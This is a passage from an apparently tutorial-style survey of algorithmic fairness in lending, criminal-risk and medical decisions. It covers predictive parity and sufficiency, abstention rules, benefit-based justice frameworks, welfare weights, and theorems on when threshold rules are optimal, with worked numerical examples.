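Their algorithm, FairBayes-DPP, first checks the condition and gives a warning if it fails. Otherwise it tries many cut-offs for one group, finds the cut-offs that give the other groups the same PPV, and keeps the combination with the smallest loss. In a simulation where one group had a base rate of 0.2 and the other 0.6, the exact best rule removed a PPV gap of 11 percentage points and reduced accuracy only from 78.1 to 77.8 percent. In another experiment, they predicted 27 attributes, such as "bangs" or "big nose", from photographs of celebrities, with men and women as the groups.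 The condition failed only for "young". PPV parity can therefore often be achieved with group-specific cut-offs and little reduction in accuracy, but someone who imposes it without checking the condition could get an unintended rule.

### Equal PPV and equal FOR together

Full sufficiency takes away a freedom that PPV parity leaves to the bank. Everyone in a group is either accepted or refused, so the group's base rate is a weighted average of its PPV and its FOR. With μ for the share accepted,

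π = μ × PPV + (1 − μ) × FOR, and therefore μ = (π − FOR) / (PPV − FOR).

Once the bank has chosen a common PPV and a common FOR, this formula determines the share of each group it must accept, so it can no longer accept as many people as the PPV allows. If the PPV is 0.8 and the FOR is 0.2, it must accept two thirds of a group with a base rate of 0.6 and one third of a group with a base rate of 0.4.

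Baumann and colleagues plot the possible rules with PPV on the horizontal axis and FOR on the vertical axis. For a given PPV above a group's base rate, the threshold rule accepts the most people, so it leaves the fewest repayers among the refused and has the lowest FOR. The bank can also accept fewer people at the same PPV, which raises the FOR toward the base rate. Each group's possible rules therefore form a region whose lower edge consists of threshold rules and whose upper limit is the group's base rate.

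Sufficiency requires a point that lies in both groups' regions. At a given PPV, the lowest FOR that both groups can reach is on the higher of their two edges. The group with the higher edge keeps its threshold rule, but this point lies inside the other group's region. With a threshold rule for that group, the bank would make too few mistaken refusals, so it has to add some.

An example from Benger and Ligett makes this concrete. Two groups have 1,000 applicants each, and both kinds of error are equally costly. In group 0, 150 people have a success probability of 0.9, 150 have 0.7, 300 have 0.5, 300 have 0.2 and 100 have 0.1. In group 1, 400 have 0.85, 450 have 0.3 and 150 have 0.12. The best rule under sufficiency has a PPV of 80 percent and an FOR of 31 percent. In group 0 this is a plain threshold that accepts the 300 people with 0.7 or more. Group 1 is harder:

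| Group 1 | Accepted with 0.85 (of 400) | Accepted with 0.3 or 0.12 (of 600) | PPV | FOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold rule with the right PPV | 400 | 40 | 80% | 25% |
| One rule that satisfies sufficiency | 337 | 31 | 80% | 31% |

The bank draws lots and refuses 63 people who have an 85 percent chance of repaying, while it lends to 31 people whose chance is 30 percent or less. It does this only so that refusals are wrong equally often in groups 0 and 1. Overall accuracy falls from 75.4 percent without the constraint to 72.4 percent with it.

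Baumann and colleagues state as a theorem that, in all groups but one, the best rule under sufficiency rejects some people while accepting weaker members of the same group. In each of their three simulated populations, the best rule was not a threshold rule for the group with the higher base rate.

They mention that both groups can keep a threshold in one exceptional case, where the two edges cross. They treat this as a coincidence, but the overlap of the two regions has a corner there, and a corner can be the best point for a range of costs. If the bank in the example breaks even at 0.4 instead of 0.5, the best point is such a crossing, with a PPV of about 68 percent and an FOR of about 24 percent. Each group then has a threshold, and the bank decides at random only for people exactly at it. The theorem therefore usually holds, but not for every population and every set of costs.

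### Scores with a limited number of values

Baumann and colleagues assume that every group has members at every success probability between 0 and 1. Actual scores often take far fewer values, such as the ten in COMPAS. Benger and Ligett solve the problem for any finite set of scores calibrated within each group, and they allow decision rules to be randomized.

Let a group's scores be s₁ > s₂ > ... > s_m, and let P_i be the share of the group with score s_i. To get the highest PPV for a given share of acceptances μ, the bank accepts people from the top down and flips coins only at the last score it reaches, s_k. The PPV is then

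PPV = s_k + c_k / μ, where c_k is the sum of P_i × (s_i − s_k) over all scores above s_k.

Combining this with the formula for the base rate removes μ and gives the edge of the group's region:

FOR = ((π − c_k) × PPV − s_k × π) / (PPV − s_k − c_k).

In group 0 of the example, π is 0.46, and for s_k = 0.5 the value of c_k is 0.15 × 0.4 + 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.09. A PPV of 0.8 then gives an FOR of (0.37 × 0.8 − 0.23) / (0.8 − 0.59) = 0.31, as in the example. The highest and lowest scores contribute straight segments to the edge, and each score between them contributes a curved arc. These pieces meet at the plain thresholds, which need no coin flips.

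The bank can reach the inside of the region by following an edge rule part of the time and otherwise running a lottery that accepts the same share of the group. As it uses the lottery more often, the PPV and the FOR both move linearly toward the base rate. The rule for group 1 in the table is a mixture of this kind.

The best common point always lies on the edge of the overlap, because for a given total number of acceptances, a higher PPV means fewer errors of both kinds. Benger and Ligett's algorithm follows this edge from left to right, starting at the higher of the two base rates. It divides the edge into stretches on which each group stays on a single arc. The two arcs cross where a quadratic equals zero, so each stretch has at most two crossings. On each piece between crossings, the lowest cost is either at an end or at a root of another quadratic. The algorithm compares these candidates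 and returns the exact optimum. It needs only the scores, the share of each group with each score, and the relative size of the groups, so a bank can use it without retraining its model.

The same algorithm can also find the sufficient rule closest to equalized odds, which sufficiency generally rules out. Benger and Ligett measure the distance by how far each group's true and false positive rates are from the overall rates, averaged over all people. For a given number of acceptances, this distance also shrinks as the PPV rises, so the closest rule lies on the same edge.

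### Results for credit scores and COMPAS

Benger and Ligett tested the method on credit scores and COMPAS, comparing white and black people and giving false positives and false negatives equal weight. In each pair of figures, the first is for white people.

| | Accuracy | PPV | FOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit scores, no constraint | 0.8819 | 0.91 / 0.79 | 0.20 / 0.13 |
| Most accurate sufficient rule | 0.8676 | 0.91 | 0.23 |
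| Sufficient rule closest to equalized odds | 0.8659 | 0.93 | 0.26 |
| COMPAS, no constraint | 0.6629 | 0.66 / 0.68 | 0.33 / 0.36 |
| Most accurate sufficient rule | 0.6563 | 0.64 | 0.33 |
| Sufficient rule closest to equalized odds | 0.6526 | 0.68 | 0.36 |

Requiring sufficiency lowers accuracy by 1.4 percentage points for the credit scores and 0.7 for COMPAS. Switching from there to the rule closest to equalized odds lowers it by less than another half point in both cases. Benger and Ligett found similarly small losses in a test on census incomes, where they had to estimate the calibrated scores themselves.

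Sufficiency harms some applicants in both groups in ways the accuracy figures don't show. In the credit example, the best sufficient rule for black applicants is a threshold, and raising their PPV from 0.79 to 0.91 requires a stricter one. The share of refused black applicants who would have repaid rises from 13 to 23 percent. White applicants keep almost the same PPV, but their rule can't be a threshold, so some are refused while weaker white applicants are accepted.

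With COMPAS, the most accurate rule that satisfies sufficiency labels every black defendant with a score of 5 or more as a likely reoffender. For white defendants, the exact rule needs randomization, and the nearest plain threshold is a score of 6. The constraint lowers the PPV for black defendants from 0.68 to 0.64, so more of them get the unfavorable label. Baumann and colleagues found a change in the same direction. The rule closest to equalized odds has the same PPV and FOR for black defendants as the unconstrained rule, so it changes only the rule for white defendants.

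Neither example is close to a real decision. A lender would not treat a default as exactly as costly as refusing a loan that would have been repaid, and Hardt and colleagues assumed a break-even probability of 0.82 for similar data. For COMPAS, Benger and Ligett assigned each score the reoffending rate for both races combined and treated it as calibrated for each race, which is only approximately true.

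### Leaving some cases undecided

Canetti and colleagues avoid the lotteries within a group by letting the decision maker leave some cases undecided. Each group gets two thresholds. The bank accepts people above the upper one, refuses people below the lower one, and passes everyone in between to another process, such as an interview with a loan officer. They prove that it's always possible to choose thresholds that make the PPV and the FOR equal across groups among the people the bank decides on.

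In the earlier example, where the score takes the values 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8, if the bank accepts only people with 0.8, refuses only those with 0.1 and defers the decision on those with 0.4, the PPV is 80 percent and the FOR is 10 percent in both groups. 50 people in group 0 and 25 in group 1 would have to wait for a second decision.

With a more elaborate deferral rule, the bank can also equalize the true and false positive rates. It defers people at random, with probabilities that depend on score and group, until the remaining people have the same distribution of scores in both groups. Because the scores are calibrated, the remaining people also have the same base rate in both groups. The criteria then no longer conflict, and any single threshold gives both groups equal values on all four measures. On the COMPAS data, Canetti and colleagues did this in three ways, by deferring only white defendants,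 only black defendants, or the same share of each group.

The impossibility theorems still apply to the whole process, including the second decision about the people who are deferred, so it can't have equal values on all four measures. Some people are deferred even though their scores would have settled their cases easily, only because their group has too many people like them. Canetti and colleagues suggest that the overall process might still count as fair if the second decision never errs, which is a demanding standard for a loan officer or a judge. If the second decision is slow, expensive or biased, it matters a great deal which group is deferred more often.

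An advantage of abstention is that the first stage never passes over a stronger candidate for a weaker one when it uses the two thresholds. The methods of Baumann and colleagues and of Benger and Ligett decide every case, but to do so they usually give up this property.

### When no common point exists

Under the assumptions of Baumann and colleagues, there is always some PPV that both groups can reach. The bank can accept almost everyone in the group with the higher base rate and match the resulting PPV in the other group by accepting only its highest-scoring members. With a finite set of scores, there may be no such PPV. If the highest score in one group is below the base rate of the other, no common PPV can satisfy sufficiency.

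A third group makes the problem harder under either set of assumptions, because the common PPV has to be above the highest base rate and the common FOR below the lowest. With base rates of 20, 50 and 80 percent, the bank would need to divide the middle group into people who repay more than 80 percent of the time and people who repay less than 20 percent of the time, which few prediction models can do. Baumann and colleagues add that even when the groups overlap, a smaller overlap requires more departures from the threshold rules. Benger and Ligett suggest minimizing the differences in PPV and FOR when exact equality is impossible.

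A bank can always satisfy the literal definition of sufficiency by accepting everyone in one group and refusing everyone in the other. All the borrowers then belong to the same group, as do all the refused applicants, so neither set contains two groups whose repayment rates could differ.

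## Judging rules by what they do for the people decided about

Acceptance rates, error rates and predictive values do not measure how much a decision helps or harms the person who receives it. A loan helps a borrower who repays it, but a borrower who defaults may end up in debt and find it harder to get credit again. A bank that equalizes acceptance rates (statistical parity) by lending to more people who will default may leave those people worse off.

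*Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* (Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues, 2023) proposes comparing groups on what people gain or lose from the decisions. Users of the framework must choose how much each result is worth to a person, which groups to compare, which people have equal claims, and what counts as a just distribution.

### Benefits and claims

A benefit matrix has one number for each combination of decision and outcome. Hertweck, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs*, use this one for loans:

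| | Would repay | Would default |
|---|---|---|
| Loan | +10 | −5 |
| Refusal | −1 | 0 |

A refused applicant who would have repaid loses some time applying elsewhere, which counts as −1. Write w₁₁ and w₁₀ for the value of a loan to someone who repays and to someone who defaults, and w₀₁ and w₀₀ for the value of a refusal to each. An applicant with success probability p gains from a loan on average if

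p × w₁₁ + (1 − p) × w₁₀ > p × w₀₁ + (1 − p) × w₀₀.

If repayers are better off with a loan and defaulters without one, this means

p > (w₀₀ − w₁₀) / (w₁₁ − w₀₁ + w₀₀ − w₁₀).

With the numbers in the table, the applicant's break-even probability of repayment is 5/16, or 0.31. The bank in the same example earns 10 percent interest on a repaid loan and loses the whole amount on a default, so it breaks even at 1/1.1, or 0.91. Applicants between 0.31 and 0.91 would gain from loans that lose the bank money. Applicants below 0.31 are better off being refused.

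Hertweck and colleagues compare only groups in which membership plausibly causes inequality, such as men and women in a sexist society. They use this restriction to exclude cases like Hedden's coins, where being in one room or the other has no effect on how anyone's coin lands.

The remaining choice about people is who has an equal claim to benefit. It could be everyone, or only people with the same outcome, or only people who received the same decision. The answer can change the verdict on a rule completely. In the earlier bank example that satisfies equalized odds, twice as many people would repay in group 0 as in group 1. With the matrix above, the average benefits are:

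| People compared | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 4.28 | 1.64 |
| People who would repay | 7.80 | 7.80 |
| People who got a loan | 7.86 | 4.47 |

If only repayers have a claim, the bank treats the groups equally. If everyone has one, group 0 gets more than twice as much.

### Four patterns of distribution

Let V₀ and V₁ be the average benefits of the two groups, counting only people with equal claims. Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues take four patterns from political philosophy:

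- Equality (egalitarianism) requires V₀ = V₁.
- Maximin, which the philosopher John Rawls defended, picks the rule with the highest value of min(V₀, V₁), the benefit of the worse-off group.
- Priority to the worse off (prioritarianism) picks the rule with the highest value of k × min(V₀, V₁) + max(V₀, V₁), where k is greater than 1.
- A minimum level for all (sufficientarianism) requires both V₀ and V₁ to be at least some chosen level V_min.

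Suppose a bank has three rules to choose from:

| | V₀ | V₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Rule A | 8 | 3 |
| Rule B | 5 | 4 |
| Rule C | 3.5 | 3.5 |

Equality selects rule C, although both groups do better under rule B. Maximin selects B. Priority to the worse off selects A if k is below 3 and B if k is above 3. As k grows without limit, priority to the worse off becomes maximin. A minimum of 4 permits only B, while a minimum of 3 permits all three rules.

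Only equality can force a decision maker to level down. Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues suggest that its supporters could avoid this by adding a floor for each group, equal to what the group would have without any fairness requirement. (Their text says that no group may be better off than that, but their purpose requires that no group be worse off.)

### The standard criteria as special cases

The usual group fairness criteria all follow from the equality pattern, with particular matrices and claims. Suppose an acceptance is worth w₁ to everybody and a refusal w₀. The average benefit in group a is then

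V_a = w₀ + (w₁ − w₀) × acceptance rate of group a.

If w₁ and w₀ differ, equal benefits require equal acceptance rates, which is statistical parity. If only repayers have a claim, the average becomes

V_a = w₀₁ + (w₁₁ − w₀₁) × TPR of group a,

so equal benefits require equal true positive rates (TPRs). If only people who got a loan have a claim, it is

V_a = w₁₀ + (w₁₁ − w₁₀) × PPV of group a,

and equal benefits require equal positive predictive values (PPVs). The other criteria work the same way.

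| Criterion | Who is compared with whom | Condition on the matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Everyone | w₁₁ = w₁₀, w₀₁ = w₀₀, and the two values differ |
| Equal TPR | Repayers | w₁₁ ≠ w₀₁ |
| Equal FPR | Defaulters | w₁₀ ≠ w₀₀ |
| Equalized odds | Repayers with repayers, defaulters with defaulters | Both of the conditions for equal TPR and equal FPR |
| PPV parity | Accepted people | w₁₁ ≠ w₁₀ |
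| FOR parity | Refused people | w₀₁ ≠ w₀₀ |
| Sufficiency | Accepted with accepted, refused with refused | Both of the conditions for PPV and FOR parity |

In every row, the relevant numbers must also be the same for both groups. If a loan were worth more to women than to men, equal TPRs would no longer give the two groups equal benefits.

Defending statistical parity on grounds of benefit therefore requires believing that a loan is as good for someone who will default as for someone who will repay. Equal TPR doesn't require this belief, because it is compatible with almost any matrix. It assumes instead that defaulters have no claim that matters for fairness, whatever happens to them. PPV parity ignores everyone the bank refuses, so it can be satisfied even if one group gets hardly any loans.

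Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues use a cancer drug to show how the assumption behind statistical parity can cause harm. They measure outcomes in disability-adjusted life years, where −1 is the loss of one year in full health. Patients who take the drug without side effects are cured, which counts as 0. A year with untreated cancer counts as −0.4, and a year with side effects as −0.8. A patient therefore breaks even on taking the drug when the probability of avoiding side effects is 0.5. The hospital, which also has to consider costs, happens to use the same threshold.

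Members of a minority are more likely to suffer side effects, so fewer of them get the drug. To satisfy statistical parity, the hospital would treat more minority patients, all with probabilities below 0.5, or fewer majority patients, all with probabilities above 0.5. A patient with a probability of 0.3 drops from −0.4 to an average of −0.56 if treated, and one with 0.7 drops from −0.24 to −0.4 if untreated. If the hospital does some of both, both groups lose. Under maximin, the hospital would keep its rule, because it already gives each patient the better option on average.

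The example depends on the two thresholds being the same. If costs led the hospital to treat only patients above 0.7, treating more minority patients would at first help them.

### A lender's profit against its applicants' benefit

Hertweck and colleagues worked through an example using a public dataset of German loan applicants. They trained a logistic regression to predict repayment and compared men and women. They assumed that only people who would repay had a claim and used maximin as the pattern, so a rule's fairness score was the lower of the average benefits to male and female repayers.

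They tried 101 cut-offs for each sex, both as lower and as upper bounds, which gives 202 × 202 = 40,804 rules. They plotted the bank's profit per applicant against the fairness score for each rule and kept only the Pareto frontier, the rules that no other rule beats on one measure without doing worse on the other. They searched only threshold rules and left open whether these are always best under maximin.

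Under the most profitable rule, women benefited less than men. The benefit of the worse-off sex rose along the frontier, as it must, but the gap between men and women did not shrink steadily. Most rules on the frontier would lose the bank money. Among the profitable ones, Hertweck and colleagues identify three as good compromises, because increasing profit any further would sacrifice a lot of fairness for little gain. They acknowledge that no theory determines which rule to choose.

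The fairest point on the chart gives both sexes the maximum score of 10, which requires lending to everyone who would repay. A bank that cannot identify these people in advance can reach that score only by lending to nearly everybody, including many who will default. Each defaulter loses 5, but the score leaves defaulters out because they have no claim. Defining who has a claim differently would give a different frontier.

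### Maximizing welfare without a constraint

Some economists and computer scientists would drop fairness constraints. They would write down how much society values each result, including who receives it, and choose the rule with the highest total value. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) says the constraint-based approach treats constraints as ends, while this alternative treats them as means, useful only when they lead to good outcomes.

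Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020), in *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*, consider a planner who can admit a fixed share of people to a job or program. Each person admitted adds their expected outcome, multiplied by a weight ψ that depends on their group. For a yes-or-no outcome, the planner maximizes

E[ψ_A × p × D]

and so admits people in order of ψ_A × p until the places run out. If the last person admitted has ψ_A × p = κ, the threshold for group a is κ / ψ_a. With κ = 0.5 and weights of 1 and 1.25, the thresholds are 0.5 for the advantaged group and 0.4 for the disadvantaged one.

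The weights change the thresholds but give the planner no reason to change the prediction model. With a more accurate model, the planner can still follow any rule that a cruder model allows by ignoring the extra information. Better information therefore never lowers the best achievable welfare, whatever the weights. Rambachan and colleagues call this result "equity irrelevance". The planner should train the model on everything that helps prediction, including group membership, and address any concern for equity through the decision rule.

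In *Algorithmic Fairness* (2018), Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues had made the same argument against hiding race from a model. A college that wants to admit more students from a disadvantaged group can lower that group's threshold, and it will choose better among the group's applicants if it predicts their success more accurately. In their data on college admissions, including variables such as race could improve both equity and efficiency.

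Equity irrelevance assumes that the planner makes the decisions, but a private employer might use a rich model to discriminate. Rambachan and colleagues propose making firms disclose their data, training procedure and decision rule. In their model, a regulator with this information can let firms use every useful predictor and still eliminate discrimination by requiring all firms with the same prediction function to use the same decision rule. The model assumes that people with the same characteristics have the same average outcome in both groups, and that the regulator wants only to stop discrimination.

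A fairness constraint can have the same effect as welfare weights. Statistical parity leads a bank to lower one group's threshold and raise the other's. An unconstrained bank would choose the same thresholds if it added a fixed amount to the value of every loan to the first group and subtracted a fixed amount from the value of every loan to the second. *Balancing Competing Objectives with Noisy Data* (2020) interprets fairness constraints this way, as hidden welfare weights that are positive for disadvantaged groups and negative for advantaged ones. The negative weights are hard to defend as a view about welfare, since they count a loan to an advantaged applicant as a loss in itself.

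Welfare weights can also come from people's circumstances. *Assessing Group Fairness with Social Welfare Optimization* (2024) examines alpha fairness, a family of welfare functions in which one number sets how much extra weight the worse off receive. When that number is zero, only total welfare counts, and as it grows, the result approaches maximin.

### When a stricter constraint hurts everyone

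Hu and Chen (2019), in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, show that a stricter fairness constraint can reduce the number of favorable decisions in both groups. They trained linear classifiers on the Adult income data, with women and men as the groups, and measured a group's welfare by the share of its members who received the favorable prediction. They then varied the disparity the constraint permitted.

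A linear classifier has one boundary, with favorable predictions on one side. Tightening a fairness constraint moves the boundary, but a person's prediction changes only if the boundary moves past their data point. Sometimes no predictions change, so training loss rises and no one is better off. At other points, the only people whose predictions change lose a favorable one. Hu and Chen found settings where women, men and the decision maker all did worse than under a looser constraint. Always preferring the "fairer" classifier therefore violates the Pareto principle, which says to choose an option that everyone prefers.

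Their constraint limits the covariance between sex and distance from the boundary. This is an easier-to-compute substitute for the gap in predictions, so tightening the constraint doesn't guarantee a smaller gap. A bank that adjusts group thresholds after training avoids this problem. As it tightens statistical parity or equal opportunity, one group's threshold rises and the other's falls, so their acceptance rates move in opposite directions. Equalized odds doesn't guarantee this, and in Hardt and colleagues' credit data, fewer repayers in every group got loans under it than under equal opportunity. Separate thresholds also don't protect both groups when acceptance can do harm, as in the cancer example.

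The harm can also appear later. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, study how loans change borrowers' credit scores. In their model, as *The Long Arc of Fairness* (2022) explains, the score measures financial well-being, and a policy is judged by the change in a group's average score after one round of lending. Liu, Dean and colleagues show that requiring statistical parity or equal opportunity can lower a group's average score in cases where an unconstrained lender would not.

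Suppose a repaid loan raises a score by 75 points and a default lowers it by 150. The expected change is 75p − 150(1 − p), which is positive if p is above 2/3. A disadvantaged group has 100 members:

| Success probability | People | Expected change in score from a loan |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20 | +52.5 |
| 0.7 | 20 | +7.5 |
| 0.4 | 60 | −60 |

A bank that breaks even at 0.8 lends to the top 20 people, and the group's average score rises by 10.5 points. If statistical parity leads the bank to accept 40 percent of each group, the average rises by 12 points instead. If it leads the bank to accept 70 percent, the average falls by 6 points. The group gains from extra loans to people whose repayment probability is between the applicant's break-even probability and the bank's, and loses from loans to people below the applicant's. The fairness criterion alone is not enough to predict whether the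 group will gain or lose.

### Asking people what they want

*Learning to Be Fair* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2021) starts from the preferences of the people responsible for a program. The paper's example is a public defender's office in Santa Clara County, California, that could pay for clients' rides to court. A client who misses a court date may be arrested and jailed.

The obvious policy gives rides to the clients whose chance of appearing in court rises most per dollar. This favors people who live near the courthouse, because their rides are cheaper. The county's Vietnamese residents tend to live farther away. Using records of 22,283 cases, Chohlas-Wood and colleagues estimated that with a budget of about $80,000, this policy would spend $7.40 per white client and $5.38 per Vietnamese client.

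They let the office put a price on such differences. The value of a policy is

average value of the results − Σ λ_g × |spending per person in group g − spending per person overall|.

When λ is zero, only the results matter. When λ is large enough, the office spends the same on every group, so strict parity is an extreme case of this rule. Linear programming can find the best policy quickly. In simulations where the office had to learn from experience which clients benefit from help, a small λ reduced the shortfall in spending on Vietnamese clients from $3.36 to $2.21 per person under one learning method, compared with average spending of $5.

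Chohlas-Wood and colleagues surveyed 136 Americans about an imaginary county where half the residents are black and half are white, and the black residents live farther from the courthouse. Most respondents accepted fewer court appearances in exchange for more rides for black clients. Answers varied widely among both Democrats and Republicans, and the researchers conclude that a fixed fairness rule could easily miss what people want. However, the average answer in both parties gave about half of the rides to black clients, as statistical parity would require, so the survey also gives some support to parity as a compromise between people who disagree.

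### Disputed numbers

All of these methods need numbers for benefits or preferences, and it is unclear who should supply them. Hertweck and colleagues leave this to discussions between experts and representatives of the people affected, and admit that they have only sketched how this would work. Only the relative sizes of the numbers matter, which makes the task slightly easier. Two of the four numbers can be fixed at 0 and 1, so the loan matrix above needs only two more, −0.5 for a default and −0.1 for a wrongful refusal.

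A mistake in one of them can still reverse the conclusion. Suppose a default really costs the borrower 20 instead of 5. The applicant's break-even probability rises from 0.31 to 0.65, and in the equalized odds example, the average benefit in group 1 falls from 1.64 to −0.46. If the bank refused everyone in that group, the average would be −0.30, so the group would be better off without the bank's loans instead of gaining from them.

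*Preference-Informed Fairness* (2019) warns that a decision maker who estimates a minority's preferences less accurately than the majority's can introduce a new bias. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues add that people may be unwilling to say openly how much they would give up for racial parity. They suggest asking people to choose between pairs of realistic cases and inferring this amount from their choices.

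Hertweck and colleagues reply that using a standard criterion doesn't avoid these judgments, because the criterion already contains them. This is convincing for statistical parity, which fits only a narrow set of matrices. It is less convincing for equal TPR. Supporters of equal TPR have to defend the claim that only repayers count, but they don't need to know how bad a default is for the borrower, because the result is the same regardless.

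Another long-standing doubt is whether one person's benefit can be compared with another's at all. Hertweck and colleagues accept that such comparisons are difficult. They measure benefit by what people have good reason to want, such as health or money, which makes comparison easier but may not match what the people themselves prefer. Equality, maximin and priority to the worse off all require a common scale for the two groups, but the argument that a constraint makes both groups worse off requires only comparing each group with itself under a different rule.

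Another problem with welfare functions is that people may disagree about which outcome matters. Rambachan and colleagues assume that people agree, but acknowledge that they may not. They mention a health care algorithm that produced large racial disparities because it predicted the cost of treating patients, which mattered to the provider, instead of how ill the patients were.

Card and Smith (2020), in *On Consequentialism and Fairness*, conclude that judging decisions by their outcomes is a strong basis for criticizing fairness criteria. But they find that it doesn't necessarily give a workable way to choose actions, because outcomes are uncertain, people value them differently, and those values have to be combined across people. Some people also reject the approach in principle. For example, some advocates of race-blind medical tools believe it is wrong in itself to decide about a person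 on the basis of race, even if doing so gives every group better results.

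## Whether the threshold results carry over to other criteria

So far, the best rule for each criterion has come from a separate proof, but a single short calculation covers nearly all of these rules. It also shows why only some criteria can lead a bank to refuse its strongest applicants, and when single thresholds are no longer the best rule.

### One calculation for every criterion

Take one group and fix a target for it, such as a true positive rate (TPR) of 70 percent. Let d(p) again be the probability that the bank accepts a member with success probability p. For each of the criteria below, meeting the target means that

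E[d(p) × h(p)] = a fixed number,

where the average is over the group and h(p) is a straight line in p.

| Target | Condition on the rule | h(p) | h is zero at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate r | E[d] = r | 1 | nowhere |
| TPR of x | E[d × p] = x × π | p | 0 |
| FPR of y | E[d × (1 − p)] = y × (1 − π) | 1 − p | 1 |
| PPV of v | E[d × (p − v)] = 0 | p − v | v |
| FOR of w | E[d × (p − w)] = π − w | p − w | w |
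| An average benefit | E[d × m × (p − q)] = a constant | m × (p − q) | q |

In the PPV row, the distances of the accepted people from v cancel out. In the last row, q is the decision subject's break-even probability, and m = w₁₁ − w₀₁ + w₀₀ − w₁₀ is the denominator in the formula for q. If m is zero, acceptance is worth the same at every p, and h is constant.

Fixing the target first matters most for the PPV, because it is a ratio of two quantities that both depend on the rule. *Fair Bayes-Optimal Classifiers Under Predictive Parity* points out that the usual argument from hypothesis testing fails for this reason, and uses a long proof by construction instead. Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, show that the condition becomes linear once the PPV's level is fixed.

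Now put a price λ on h. Leaving out the constant factor b + c, the bank maximizes

E[d(p) × (p − t + λ × h(p))].

Both the bank's gain and the condition are averages of d, so this is a linear program, and for some multiplier on the condition the best rule meets the target. The bank accepts people for whom the sum in the inner brackets is positive. That sum is a straight line in p, so it changes sign at most once. Unless it is zero for every p, the group therefore gets a single threshold, and the bank accepts everyone above it if the sum rises with p or everyone below it if the sum falls.

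The bank still has to choose the targets, which it does by comparing the total profit at every permitted combination. The rule has the same form for every combination, so the calculation also covers criteria that permit a gap between the groups.

### Why some criteria can reverse the rule

Where h is zero, the sum equals p − t for every value of λ, so changing λ rotates the line around that point.

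Under a TPR target, the fixed point is at p = 0, where the sum is −t. A line that starts below zero can become positive only by rising, so the bank either refuses everyone or uses a lower-bound threshold. Under an FPR target, the fixed point is at p = 1, where the sum is 1 − t, which is positive, so the line must be rising if it is negative anywhere. An acceptance-rate target moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope, so the line always rises.

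A PPV target puts the fixed point at v, inside the range. If v is above t, the bank accepts people at v, but the line can slope up or down through that point. The same holds for a benefit target when q is between 0 and 1.

Under a benefit target, the line has slope 1 + λm. Usually m is positive, because success makes acceptance more valuable to the person. The line can then slope downward only if λ is negative, which means that the fairness requirement pushes the group's benefit down. Maximin, priority to the worse off and a minimum level for all never do that, since none of them improves when a group loses. So when m is positive, only the equality pattern can lead to an upper-bound rule. If m is negative, as in an aid program that most helps people who would otherwise fail, even maximin can favor the weakest applicants.

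### Wilms and Heitz's theorem

Wilms and Heitz, in *Fairness vs Performance*, proved a general version of this result with a different method. They start with any rule for one group and look for two people whose decisions can be changed together so that the group's average benefit stays the same but the decision maker gains.

Let f(p) be what the decision maker gains from accepting someone with success probability p, and g(p) what that person gains. Raise one person's chance of acceptance by ε / g(p₂) and lower another's by ε / g(p₁). The two changes in benefit cancel, and the decision maker's utility changes by

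ε × (f(p₂) / g(p₂) − f(p₁) / g(p₁)).

If the two ratios differ, either a positive or a negative ε raises the utility. The swap is impossible only when it would push someone's chance of acceptance above 1 or below 0. Wilms and Heitz consider the possible positions of the two break-even probabilities and show that a rule leaves no improving swap only if it is a lower-bound or an upper-bound threshold. If the decision subject's break-even probability is outside the range from 0 to 1, g never changes sign. The improving swap then always replaces a weaker candidate with a stronger one, so only lower-bound rules leave no such swap available.

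The threshold result extends to several groups. Suppose a fairness score depends only on the groups' average benefits, and one group's rule is not a threshold. Replacing it with a threshold rule that gives the group the same average benefit leaves the score unchanged and increases the decision maker's utility, so the original rule is not on the Pareto frontier. This holds for each of the four patterns of justice and for any degree of partial fairness, even if the benefit matrix differs between groups. It follows that no other kind of rule does better under maximin for the German lender studied by Hertweck and colleagues, who left this question open because they searched only threshold rules.

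A developer needs only the distribution of success probabilities in each group to draw the frontier. Wilms and Heitz then search over lower and upper bounds, as Hertweck and colleagues did, with 1,000 cut-offs per group.

The theorem is stated for deterministic rules and any population, which is slightly too strong. When many people have the same probability of success, the bank may need a lottery among those at the cut-off to reach the required benefit.

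### An example with benefits of 1 and −1

In Wilms and Heitz's main example, an accepted person gains 1 if Y = 1 and loses 1 if Y = 0. They compare acceptance to a treatment that saves patients who have a disease and severely harms those who don't. The person breaks even when the probability that Y = 1 is 0.5. The decision maker gains 1 from accepting someone with Y = 1 and loses 0.5 from accepting someone with Y = 0, so it breaks even at a probability of one third. The groups are equally large, with base rates of 0.45 and 0.625, and the fairness score is the gap between the groups' average benefits.

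The unconstrained rule accepts everyone above one third. The distributions that Wilms and Heitz used imply that this rule leaves a gap of about 0.26 in favor of group 1. If the permitted gap is above 0.18, the best rule accepts people above a threshold in each group. If it is below 0.18, the best rule accepts people in group 1 only if they are under a cut-off. At 0.18, it accepts everyone in group 1 and everyone above 0.42 in group 0.

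The cost of each way to lower group 1's benefit explains the switch.

| Change in group 1 | Benefit lost by the person | Utility lost by the decision maker | Cost per unit of benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept someone at 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Accept someone at 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| Accept someone at 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Refuse someone at 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Refuse someone at 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.17 |
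| Refuse someone at 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2.00 |

The decision maker loses the least by first treating people whom the treatment probably harms, starting with those just below one third. After treating all of them, the decision maker loses the least by turning away the people who would benefit most.

If the gap must be zero, the best rule accepts people above about 0.44 in group 0 and below about 0.73 in group 1, refusing the strongest 29 percent of group 1. Accepting only people above a threshold in each group could also close the gap, but the best such pair of thresholds would accept only about 9 percent of group 1. The decision maker's gain in this example is 0.75 times the person's benefit plus 0.25 for every acceptance, so at any given average benefit, accepting more people increases the gain.

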